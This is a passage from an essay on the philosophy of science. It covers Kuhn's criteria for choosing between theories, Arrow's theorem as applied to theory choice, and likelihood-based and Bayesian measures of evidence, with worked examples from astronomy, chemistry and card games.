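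In *The Road since Structure* (1991), Kuhn tried to explain why this small group of terms resists translation. He proposed that words for kinds obey a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may share members only if one includes all of the other. All dogs are mammals, so "dog" and "mammal" can belong to the same vocabulary, but nothing may be both a dog and a cat. Ptolemy's planets included the Sun, the Moon and Mars, while Copernicus's included the Earth and Mars. The two kinds overlap at Mars and neither contains the other, so an astronomer can't add Ptolemy's word to the modern vocabulary as another name for a kind. She can still learn how Ptolemy's followers used it, or list the bodies it referred to.

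Data can still be used to compare two theories when some of their terms don't translate, as Lavoisier's use of Priestley's water levels shows. But a better translation won't remove disagreements about which problems a theory should solve and what standards it should meet. If Priestley had learned Lavoisier's vocabulary perfectly and accepted every weight Lavoisier reported, he could have agreed that the new chemistry fitted the weights better and still objected that it couldn't explain why metals are alike.

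## Whether several criteria can yield one ranking

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1977) discussed how scientists choose between two theories when each explains something the other does not, as with those of Priestley and Lavoisier. Critics had accused him of making the choice "a matter of mob psychology", and he answered that scientists share five criteria for judging a theory.

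An accurate theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. A consistent one doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories about related matters. A theory has broad scope if it explains much more than the observations it was designed for. A simple theory brings order to things that would otherwise seem unconnected. A fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new connections between known ones.

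Kuhn thought these criteria guide a choice without dictating it. Scientists can disagree about how to apply each criterion and how much weight to give it. Both problems came up in the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a motionless Earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in that he needed one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to explain the main features of its motion. Predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system.

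An astronomer who cared most about agreement with physics could therefore reasonably choose Ptolemy, while a colleague who cared most about having few circles chose Copernicus. Kuhn thought such disagreements were useful. As *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* explains, he argued that a new theory may fail, so a field takes less risk if its members don't all back the same theory.

### Criteria as voters

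Kuhn argued that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing a theory, meaning no single correct procedure for turning comparisons on several criteria into one choice. He thought there were many acceptable procedures, which weigh the criteria differently. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) raised the more worrying possibility that no procedure is acceptable. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and asked how anyone could combine the rankings into one.

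The obvious method is majority rule. Suppose ecologists judge three models of how animal populations rise and fall by their accuracy, scope and simplicity. They measure accuracy by the average error of a model's predictions, scope by the number of species it covers, and simplicity by how few adjustable constants it contains.

| Model | Average error (per cent) | Species covered | Adjustable constants |
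|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Model A beats B on accuracy and simplicity, B beats C on accuracy and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle rather than a ranking. Whichever model the ecologists choose, another beats it on two of the three criteria.

People can end up in such cycles when they judge by several criteria. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May described asking 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The three candidates differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 students gave circular answers.

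The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority rule. Applied to theories, his conditions for an acceptable rule are:

1. The rule produces an overall ranking however the separate criteria order the theories.
2. If one theory is better than another by every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
3. The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare by each criterion, and not on how either compares with a third.
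4. No criterion is a dictator, that is, a criterion such that a theory that does better on it always ranks higher overall, whatever the other criteria say.

Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule based only on orderings can meet all four conditions. Okasha argued that each condition is as reasonable for theories as for elections.

Majority rule fails because it doesn't always produce a ranking. The ecologists could instead award two points for first place on each criterion, one for second and none for last. All three models would then score three points. But if they compared only A and B, with one point for first place, A would win by two points to one. Adding C turns A's win into a tie, although nothing about A or B has changed, so the points system violates the third condition.

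They could also rank the models by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. This rule meets the first three conditions but makes accuracy a dictator. Some empiricists might accept that, since they think agreement with the data matters most. Okasha objects that real data contain errors. Suppose someone takes ten slightly inaccurate readings of a quantity that increases linearly. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass through all ten points, but it will usually predict the eleventh worse than a straight line that misses most of them. A scientist who always chose the closest fit would often choose the curve over the line.

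### Two theories and a third

A cycle can occur only with three or more theories. If the ecologists were comparing only A and B, A would win, B would win or the two would tie, and each of these results is a consistent ranking.

May had already proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a verdict (possibly a tie), counts all voters equally, treats both options alike, and lets any option that is tied or ahead win if one more voter moves towards it. The proof starts from the fact that only the totals matter when voters count equally. If the totals are equal and every voter switches sides, the totals stay the same, so a rule that treats both options alike must give a tie. One more vote for an option breaks the tie, and further votes for it can't undo its win, so the option with more votes wins.

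The demand for equal votes is hard to defend when the voters are criteria. A chemist might give accuracy three votes and each of Kuhn's other four criteria one. The more accurate theory would then win if any other criterion also favored it, but lose if all four favored its rival. With only two theories, this rule also meets Arrow's conditions, as do many others. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a choice between two theories, but Kuhn's problem remains because the chemist's colleagues may prefer different weights.

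A third model can change a choice that seemed clear. Ecologists who know only models A and B will choose A. If someone then proposes C, which beats A, they may switch to it, even though B, which they have already rejected, beats C. If they compare two of the three models and then compare the winner with the remaining one, the model considered last will always win.

The history of astronomy has a milder example, without a cycle. An astronomer choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus might have been willing to give up the accepted physics to account for the phases of Venus. Once Tycho's system was also an option, he could account for the phases without giving up that physics.

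Okasha notes that Kuhn's examples all involve two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But scientists often consider more than two. Climate researchers, for example, compare many models. Similarly, when two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

### Using more than the order

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only orderings. An ordering doesn't record how far ahead a theory is, or whether a lead on one criterion is large compared with a lead on another. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a voting rule with richer information can satisfy Arrow's other requirements. That information must allow comparisons between voters, because measuring the strength of each voter's preferences separately is not enough.

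Okasha argues that scientists sometimes have this kind of information. One of his examples is the Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between curves. The score of a curve is

log L − k,

where L is the probability of the data if the curve is correct, and k is the number of adjustable constants in its family. A straight line has two such constants and a parabola has three. Suppose log L is −20 for the best straight line and −19.5 for the best parabola. The scores are −22 and −22.5, so the line wins. If log L for the parabola were −15, its score would be −18 and it would win. In both cases the parabola fits better and the line is simpler, so a rule that used only the orderings could not tell the cases apart.

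The ecologists can escape their cycle in a similar way. They might score each model by

species covered / (average error × adjustable constants).

A scores 0.10, B 0.19 and C 0.22, so C ranks first and A last. Under this formula, halving the error raises a score as much as doubling the number of species. Writing the error as 0.04 instead of 4 per cent doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same amount.

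But another ecologist might care more about accuracy and square the error before dividing. The scores would then be 0.0250 for A, 0.0313 for B and 0.0247 for C. B would come first, and C would drop from first place to last. Okasha expects this kind of result. Richer information makes many rules acceptable, which takes us from Arrow's problem back to Kuhn's, unless someone can show that one of the rules is correct. (Statisticians have arguments of this kind for the Akaike criterion.)

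Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that richer information is available often enough. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any adjustable constants to count. One theory may be more fruitful than another, but it is hard to see what "twice as fruitful" would mean. Even when scientists have numbers, they often have to choose how to calculate them. Statisticians usually measure the misfit between theory and data by adding up squared errors, but Stegenga points out that they could use fourth powers. In the ecologists' formula, raising the error to the fourth power would put A first, and each of the three models can win if the ecologists choose the right power.

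He also thinks that probability won't solve the problem. To turn simplicity, scope and the other criteria into a theory's probability before the data come in, we would need a rule for combining them, and Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule as well.

Okasha (2015) agreed in his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, that the escape works only in some cases, but denied that the criteria must share a single scale. Scientists can compare a 10 per cent loss of scope with a 15 per cent gain in accuracy even if they measure the two in different units. This is correct, and the ecologists' formula works this way. But such comparisons require every criterion to have a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios. Statisticians comparing curves may have such criteria, but Priestley and Lavoisier did not.

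Stegenga also objects that philosophers have never agreed on a list of criteria, whereas a country can list its voters. This objection applies even to a choice between two theories. Carl Hempel included the prediction of new phenomena, and Bas van Fraassen included elegance. People can also split a criterion in two. A beats B by two criteria to one, but if the ecologists divide scope into the range of species and the range of habitats, and B is ahead on both, the vote is tied. Stegenga concedes that none of this helps anyone avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to any reasonable list.

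Some philosophers have looked for a way to rate theories that gives more information than an ordering but is less precise than a number. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes the approach in its title, and Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also considers grades. Grades such as "good" and "poor" can show that two theories are close on one criterion and far apart on another. To add up the grades, scientists would still have to decide whether "good" for scope is worth as much as "good" for accuracy.

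### Orderings that cannot occur

Arrow's first condition requires a rule that can handle every combination of orderings. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that most of these combinations are impossible for any given set of theories. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, and new data can likewise change which theory fits best, but no data could give a straight line more adjustable constants than a parabola.

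Three theories can be ranked in thirteen ways, if ties count. Two criteria give 13 × 13 = 169 combinations of rankings, but if simplicity can rank the theories in only one way, just 13 remain. Some accuracy rankings are also impossible. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line, and an acceptable rule for combining the rankings doesn't have to cover cases where the line fits better.

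Morreau argues that a rule other than majority rule may succeed if it has fewer cases to handle. Majority rule could still lead to the ecologists' cycle, because even if the number of species and constants in each model is fixed, the data could put A first for accuracy, B second and C third.

Okasha accepted that he had overlooked this restriction, but replied that economists have proved versions of Arrow's theorem that don't need every combination, and that nobody had yet shown whether one of them applies when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary freely. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Nguyen pointed out in 2019 that acceptable rules exist for the restricted cases Morreau describes.

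An example shows how this is possible. Suppose that only simplicity and accuracy count, and that theory A is simpler than B, which is simpler than C. One rule always puts A first and ranks B and C by accuracy. It always gives a ranking, and it never puts a theory below one that is worse on both criteria. The order of any two theories doesn't depend on the third. Neither criterion is a dictator, because C can rank above the simpler B, and A stays first even when it is the least accurate.

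This rule is unsuitable for choosing theories because it would keep A in first place however badly A fitted the data. But any alternative has a related fault. Okasha reports a proof by John Weymark that, when neither criterion allows ties, every rule that meets the conditions lets one criterion alone decide how to rank at least one pair out of any three theories. Morreau may be right that Arrow's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but rules that use only orderings still can't balance simplicity against accuracy for every pair.

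The rule also treats similar cases differently. It ranks C above the simpler B if C is more accurate, but ranks A above B because A is simpler, even if B is more accurate. Morreau proves that if a set of theories is varied enough, no rule can treat all such cases alike while also respecting unanimous verdicts and avoiding a dictator. He constructs such a set of twelve theories, but leaves open whether real science contains similar sets. He also thinks scientists may have good reasons to treat some cases differently. For example, simplicity might deserve more weight in physics than in ecology.

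### Do the criteria indicate truth?

Scientists could agree on a rule for ranking theories without knowing whether the top-ranked theory is the most likely to be true. In the chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton warns that calling the criteria "values", as Kuhn did, suggests that people are free to choose them. Two people can hold opposing values without either being mistaken, unlike two people who disagree about a fact. A preference for simple theories would then be a matter of taste. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, also finds Kuhn's values ungrounded, and argues that good methodological rules are reliable ways of reaching the truth. He admits that scientists still need judgement to decide how much each rule matters in a given case.

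Samuel Schindler defends the link between theoretical virtues and truth in *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018). He argues that some theories have all the standard virtues: they fit the data, agree with other accepted theories, unify many phenomena simply and lead to new discoveries. If simplicity and unity had nothing to do with truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence that a theory with both also fit the data so well. We can explain the combination if the theory is at least approximately true.

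With such a theory, scientists would also not need to agree on weights. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* points out that if one theory is ahead on every criterion, scientists will all choose it, whether they care most about simplicity, scope or anything else. Its example is Newton's physics, which it says surpassed Descartes's on every criterion. This is doubtful, because Descartes's followers explained motion by contact between bodies and would have counted Newton's unexplained gravity against his theory.

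A sceptic can also point to a false theory that had many virtues. Benjamin Franklin explained positive and negative electric charge as differences in the pressure of a single fluid. His theory unified phenomena that earlier theories had attributed to two fluids, and it accounted for effects that each rival had covered only in part, but the fluid does not exist. Schindler could answer that Franklin's theory was partly true, because it correctly connected the two kinds of charge. But then we can infer from a theory's virtues only that some part of it is right, and we still don't know which part.

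Van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that simplicity and explanatory power give us reasons to use a theory, but no further reason to believe it. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), questions turning to simplicity or generality when the data don't settle a choice. She has proposed other virtues, including novelty and a preference for theories that recognise many different kinds of things. Someone using her list may favour a theory because it departs from accepted views, while someone applying Kuhn's criterion of consistency would count that against it. Both lists allow agreement with the data to count, so a sceptic can accept that accuracy matters and still ask why the other items on Kuhn's list should be signs of truth.

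Whether scientists should prefer the simpler explanation may depend on the subject. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that when scientists appeal to simplicity, they are relying on assumptions about the part of the world they are studying. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. One disease that causes both affects 1 person in 1,000. Two unrelated diseases, one causing the fever and the other the rash, each affect 1 person in 100, so about 1 person in 10,000 has both. A doctor who prefers the simpler diagnosis is choosing the one that is ten times more common. But if each of the two diseases affected 1 person in 10, about 1 person in 100 would have both, and the simpler diagnosis would be ten times less common. Whether the doctor should prefer one disease to two depends on how common the diseases are, which she can learn by counting patients.

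## How probability measures support for one theory over another

Physicists can't count universes to learn how often gravity bends light by the amount Einstein predicted, the way a doctor can count patients to learn how common a disease is. But they can often calculate how probable their measurements would be if Einstein's theory were true, and how probable they would be if Newton's were. Some philosophers and statisticians think that comparing these two probabilities is enough to measure how strongly the measurements support one theory over the other.

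### The law of likelihood

The likelihood of a theory is the probability of the data if the theory is true, which is different from the probability that the theory is true. In *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), Ian Hacking proposed a rule for using likelihoods and called it the law of likelihood. Data E favour theory H₁ over theory H₂ if

P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂),

and the likelihood ratio, P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), measures how strongly they do so. The geneticist and statistician A. W. F. Edwards built a general account of scientific inference on likelihoods in 1972, and the statistician Richard Royall published another in 1997.

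The eclipse photographs of 1919 show how the calculation works. Suppose the errors follow the usual bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the astronomers measure a bending of x arcseconds. The likelihood ratio for Einstein's prediction of 1.75 over the Newtonian 0.87 is then

exp{[(x − 0.87)² − (x − 1.75)²] / (2σ²)}.

The Príncipe plates gave a deflection of 1.61 arcseconds, with a published probable error of 0.30. A probable error is about two thirds of a standard deviation, so σ is about 0.44, and the likelihood ratio favours Einstein's prediction over the Newtonian one by about 4 to 1. The 4-inch telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 arcseconds with a much smaller error, which raises the ratio to around a hundred million to 1.

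Ranking theories by likelihood can't produce the kind of cycle the ecologists faced. If the data favour A over B by 3 to 1, and B over C by 2 to 1, they favour A over C by 6 to 1. Adding a fourth theory doesn't change the ratio between A and B. Both results hold because every likelihood is a number on the same scale.

The law of likelihood always compares two theories. Elliott Sober thinks it should, because scientists can test a theory only against a rival. *Critical Notice*, a review of his *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), identifies this as one of the book's two main themes. One reason for Sober's view is that a low likelihood doesn't count against a theory by itself. If someone tosses a fair coin twenty times, any particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a million, but getting that sequence isn't by itself a reason to think the coin unfair. It becomes a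 reason only if another theory about the coin makes that sequence more probable.

We can't always use a theory's denial as the rival. For example, nobody can use the statement "general relativity is false" to calculate how far starlight should bend. Philosophers call such a denial a catch-all, because it covers Newton's theory, every other stated alternative and all the alternatives that nobody has thought of. Eddington could say how probable his plates were under Einstein's theory and under Newton's, but not how probable they were if Einstein was wrong.

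### Support and belief

Royall distinguished between asking what an observation tells us about one hypothesis as against another, asking what to believe, and asking what to do. The likelihood ratio answers only the first of these questions. To decide what to believe, we also need to know how probable the hypotheses were before the observation:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

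The term on the left is the posterior odds, the odds between the two theories after taking the data into account. It equals the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, describes a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of a disease by 9. A positive result raises an even chance of disease to 90 per cent, but it leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance still below 1 per cent. The result favours disease over health by the same ratio in both cases.

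One of Royall's own examples, which can look like an objection to the law, shows that evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis that remains improbable. Someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. The probability of this is 1/52 if the deck is ordinary and 1 if every card in it is an ace of diamonds, so the draw favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Nobody would conclude from this that the deck was a trick one, and reasonably so, because such decks are rare. If one deck in a million is a trick deck, the odds are still about 19,000 to 1 against it after the draw. The same card also favours an ordinary deck over a deck containing only kings.

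Bayesians, who use this equation to update their beliefs, need prior odds to start from. Sober accepts prior odds that rest on counted cases or on a well-tested theory. For example, Mendelian genetics implies that if both parents carry one copy of a gene, their child has an even chance of also carrying exactly one. He objects when a physicist makes up a prior for general relativity based on how confident she feels. Titelbaum answers that such a prior needn't be a whim, since it may reflect a considered view about, for instance, how much simplicity matters. Still, reasonable physicists may disagree about that.

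Giving up prior odds also has a drawback. Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, argues that no rule based purely on likelihoods is a good guide to how far scientists should commit themselves to a hypothesis. This matters less when reporting what an experiment found than when deciding what to do next.

Hacking himself came to doubt the law of likelihood. In *Likelihood*, a review of Edwards's book, Hacking (1972) considered an army that numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and loses one at random to the enemy. Suppose the lost tank is number 2,000. If the army had N tanks, where N is at least 2,000, the chance of losing that one was 1/N. A total of exactly 2,000 therefore has a higher likelihood than any other, and twice the likelihood of 4,000. This odd result worried Hacking less than what "twice" meant. A physicist measuring a length could get data that give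 one value twice the likelihood of another, and Hacking saw no reason to say that the support was equally strong in the two cases. Vieland (2016) calls this the evidence calibration problem.

A Bayesian can answer that a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds in both cases. Someone who refuses to assign odds has to explain in some other way what the ratio measures.

### An observer who expects the effect

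The likelihood ratio lets us calculate how much an observer's expectations weaken her evidence. Suppose an effect has a probability of 0.9 if theory A is true and 0.2 if theory B is true. If the observer never made mistakes, her report that the effect occurred would favour A by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1, and her report that it didn't would favour B by 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1.

Now suppose that the observer believes A and tends to see what she expects. When the effect is present she reports it 95 per cent of the time, but she also reports it 30 per cent of the time when it is absent. If A is true, she can report the effect either because it occurred and she noticed it, or because it didn't occur and she made a mistake:

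P(report | A) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.885.

If B is true,

P(report | B) = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.43.

Her report favours A by 0.885/0.43, or about 2.1 to 1, less than half the ratio for a perfect observer. If she doesn't report the effect, the probabilities are 0.115 under A and 0.57 under B, which favours B by about 5 to 1. So the absence of a report is stronger evidence for B than a report is for A, even though she believes A and expected to see the effect. This is a counterexample to the sceptic's premise that an observation always favours the theory it depends on.

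The next table keeps the two theories the same and varies how often the observer reports an effect that isn't there.

| Reports the effect when present | Reports it when absent | A report favours A by | No report favours B by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 95% | 30% | 2.1 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 95% | 90% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

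In general, let h be the probability that she reports the effect when it is present, f the probability that she reports it when it is absent, and p the probability of the effect according to a theory. The probability of a report under that theory is f + (h − f)p. Subtracting the value for B from the value for A gives

P(report | A) − P(report | B) = (h − f)(p_A − p_B).

If the theories disagree about the effect, this difference is zero only when h equals f, that is, when she is just as likely to report the effect whether or not it occurs. For Pettersson's assistants in Vienna, h and f were nearly equal. If h were smaller than f, her reports would still be informative, but a report of the effect would favour B.

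A biased observer can also provide stronger evidence by repeating the experiment. Suppose she watches twenty independent trials and reports the effect in eighteen. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the eighteen reports and the two failures to report gives nearly 18,000 to 1 for A. A colleague who first thought B a thousand times more probable than A should now think A about eighteen times more probable than B. Titelbaum describes the same kind of convergence in two people who start with opposite hunches about the colours of the balls in an urn and then watch someone draw from it. Opinions converge this way only if both people accept the same likelihoods.

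Comparing theories by probability also requires allowing for the observer's errors. Suppose theory A predicts the effect in 90 of 100 trials and theory B predicts it in 20. The observer reports the effect 95 per cent of the time when it is present and 60 per cent of the time when it is absent. If B is true, she will report it about 67 times. That is closer to 90 than to 20, so someone who trusts every report will wrongly choose A. Someone who knows her error rates will expect about 92 reports if A is true and 67 if B is, and so will choose B.

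Mistaken reports also limit how much one report can prove. Suppose an observer reports an effect 95 per cent of the time when it is present and 30 per cent of the time when it is absent. Even if A made the effect certain and B made it impossible, a report of the effect would favour A by only 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2 to 1. The ratio of a hundred million to one from Sobral has a similar weakness, because it allows only for random errors. Suppose there was one chance in a hundred that an unnoticed fault had spoiled the plates, making them equally likely to show any bending between 0 and 3 arcseconds. The ratio would then drop to about 290 to 1, which still strongly favours Einstein, but the exact number would depend mostly on how likely one thinks such a fault was.

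### When the rivals disagree about the observer

Supporters of A and B may not accept the same error rates. Suppose A's supporters think the observer reports the effect 30 per cent of the time when it is absent, while B's supporters put this at 85 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, the law of likelihood still holds when people disagree about likelihoods, but applies to each person's separately. Using A's supporters' figure, a report of the effect favours A by 2.1 to 1, and using B's supporters' figure, by 1.08 to 1. The two camps disagree about how strong the evidence is, but they will always agree about which theory it favours if both think the observer reports the effect more often when it is present than when it is absent.

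The problem is harder when the error rates depend on which theory is true. An instrument might work well if A is true but produce false signals if B is true, because B implies that something else in the apparatus triggers it. Suppose that under A the instrument gives a signal 95 per cent of the time when the effect is present and 30 per cent of the time when it is absent, while under B it gives a signal 95 per cent of the time in either case. The probability of a signal is then 0.885 under A and 0.95 under B, so a signal now slightly favours B. B's supporters have made their theory fit the signal by adding a claim about the instrument.

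That claim has consequences of its own. If the two camps can agree on a way to remove the effect, they can run a hundred trials without it. A's supporters would expect about 30 signals and B's supporters about 95. Chadwick settled the dispute in Vienna this way by blocking the particles, and Wood settled the one in Nancy by removing the prism. But the method requires a condition in which both sides agree the effect is absent. If Blondlot had claimed that N-rays reached the screen with or without a prism, Wood would have needed another test.

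### The ace of spades

Some philosophers think the law of likelihood gives wrong answers even when nobody disputes the probabilities. In 2007 Branden Fitelson described someone who draws a card at random from an ordinary deck and tells us only that it is a spade. We want to know whether this favours the hypothesis that the card is the ace of spades or the hypothesis that it is black.

Suppose a card is drawn from a standard deck and we learn only that it is a spade. The probability of its being a spade is 1 if it is the ace of spades and 1/2 if it is black. By the law of likelihood, the information therefore favours "ace of spades" over "black" by 2 to 1. But a spade must be black, and it has only a 1 in 13 chance of being the ace. It seems absurd that data should favour a hypothesis that is probably false over one that they guarantee.

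One reply is that the two hypotheses aren't rivals, since the ace of spades is black. Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive Confirmation*, compared four accounts of what it means for evidence to favour one hypothesis over another and preferred the law of likelihood. He applied it only to hypotheses that can't both be true.

Titelbaum designed another example to avoid this reply. In the card game Hearts, a player receives a card she doesn't want. The two of hearts would mildly annoy her, while any other heart or the queen of spades would make her angry. Someone glimpses the card and sees only that it is a heart. The probability of a heart is 1 if she is mildly annoyed and 12/13 if she is angry, so the law slightly favours mild annoyance, even though twelve of the thirteen hearts would make her angry.

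Sober replies that the law is a fallback for cases like the eclipse, in which nobody has an objective prior probability for either theory. In a card game everyone knows the priors, so we can use Bayesian methods and accept the results. Titelbaum objects that if a few unknown cards go missing from the deck, we no longer know the priors, but our judgement about the examples stays the same. He also asks why we should trust the law where we can't check it if it fails where we can. He compares it to a magazine that is unreliable on the one local story its reader knows about. *Evidence and Evolution*, a review of Sober's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks why he doesn't simply admit that in such cases we don't know which hypothesis the evidence supports.

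The examples look less damaging given that the likelihood ratio compares the factors by which evidence raises the probabilities of two hypotheses. Learning that the card is a spade raises the probability of "ace of spades" from 1/52 to 1/13, a factor of four, and the probability of "black" from 1/2 to 1, a factor of two. The likelihood ratio is the first factor divided by the second. It correctly shows that the probability of the ace rose more in proportion, but a probability that starts at 1/2 can at most double.

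We could instead compare each hypothesis with its own denial. In the Hearts example, a heart is 4.25 times as probable if the player is mildly annoyed as if she isn't, and 36 times as probable if she is angry as if she isn't. These ratios agree with most people's intuitions, but calculating them requires the probability of the data if each hypothesis is false. That probability is easy to calculate for a deck of cards, but Eddington did not have it for theories of gravity.

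So "favours" can mean at least two things, and the likelihood ratio measures only the one needed to revise the odds between two theories that can't both be true. The ratio shouldn't replace a judgement about how well the evidence supports either theory on its own.

The Hearts example also shows that the law needs definite hypotheses. "She is angry" covers thirteen possible cards, and we can calculate its likelihood only because we know that they are equally probable. Similarly, a theory of gravity with an adjustable constant has no single likelihood until someone decides how probable each value of the constant is, and that decision brings back the prior probabilities that the law was supposed to avoid.

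### Which assumption to blame

Likelihoods also depend on auxiliary assumptions, which is why Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

One of Duhem's examples was an experiment on the speed of light. Supporters of Newton's particle theory had calculated that light should travel faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied that it should travel more slowly. Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it travels more slowly, and many people thought he had refuted the particle theory. Duhem argued that Foucault had refuted the combination of the particle theory and assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Physicists who cared enough could have kept the particles and changed the other assumptions.

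The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2009) describes how astronomers twice had to choose between blaming Newton's laws and blaming another assumption. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from those laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

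Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the known planets can explain. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. In 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, told Le Verrier he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Nobody could reliably repeat the sighting. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity in 1915.

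Probability theory can describe how much a failed prediction should reduce confidence in each of the assumptions behind it. Suppose an astronomer in 1840 is 95 per cent sure of Newton's laws and, independently, 70 per cent sure that there are only seven planets. Suppose also that Uranus can't stray as it does if both are true, and is equally likely to stray in all other cases. The following table shows how her confidence should change, and how it should change for a colleague who is only 50 per cent sure of Newton's laws.

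| | Newton's laws, before | Newton's laws, after | Seven planets, before | Seven planets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer | 95% | 85% | 70% | 10% |
| Colleague | 50% | 23% | 70% | 54% |

She should mostly doubt the assumed number of planets, and he should mostly doubt Newton's theory. The philosopher Jon Dorling used calculations like these in 1979 to argue that scientists who protect a well-established theory from an awkward result may be rational. But the conclusion depends on prior probabilities, so the orbit of Uranus alone can't show which astronomer is right.

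Astronomers proposed unseen planets to explain anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. They could tell that only the first proposal was right because each planet would have had other observable consequences. If an eighth planet existed but had nothing to do with the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, it would have had about one chance in 180 of lying within a degree of the predicted place along the zodiac. Galle's observation of a planet there therefore favours Le Verrier's explanation over that coincidence by a large ratio. Each careful search that failed to find Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, counted against its existence. If a search had an 80 per cent chance of finding Vulcan if it was there, its failure favoured "no such planet" by 5 to 1.

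W. V. O. Quine went much further than Duhem. He wrote that people can keep any statement "come what may" if they make big enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. For example, someone who insists that there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none there can keep her belief by saying that she is hallucinating.

In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan (1990) replies that people can do this, but that Quine hasn't shown it to be reasonable. He points out that Quine examines only one rule for choosing theories, to reject any that conflict with the evidence, and ignores any other rules scientists may have. He also distinguishes the claim that every theory has some rival equally well supported by the evidence from the claim that all its rivals are.

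Evidence can underdetermine an answer, fitting several incompatible possibilities equally well, and still rule out others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spends exactly $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and we can't tell which from the total. But she can't have bought six oranges, because they would have cost $12.

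### Theories that no observation separates

Some ties between theories may be permanent, but others are temporary. In the apple example, a receipt would settle the matter. The phases of Venus supported Tycho and Copernicus equally, but other observations could bear on whether the Earth moves.

Bas van Fraassen's example in *The Scientific Image* comes from Newton, who believed in absolute space and thought that the centre of the solar system was at rest in it. Suppose someone else accepts all of Newton's laws but claims that the whole system is moving through absolute space at a constant velocity u. This adds the same u to the velocity v of every body. The force on a body of mass m is then

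F = m × d(v + u)/dt = m × dv/dt,

because u doesn't change with time. The forces stay the same, and so do the distances between bodies, since everything moves together. Nobody could detect the difference by watching planets, pendulums or anything else that obeys these laws. For any data of this kind, the likelihood ratio between the two theories is exactly 1. Collecting more data only multiplies the odds by 1 again.

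Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied to this sort of example in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Their first argument was that nobody can know that a tie is permanent. A theory's predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions, and both these assumptions and the available instruments change as science develops. Two theories that agree on every observation today may disagree once scientists learn something new.

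The history of absolute velocity partly supports the view that theories that predict the same data may not always do so. If Michelson and Morley's ether was at rest in absolute space, physicists could use light to measure the Earth's absolute velocity, and the two Newtonian theories would no longer predict the same data. The Michelson–Morley experiment found no such velocity, and physicists later gave up the ether. This shows only that the equivalence could have ended, and someone who thinks it permanent can point out that it didn't.

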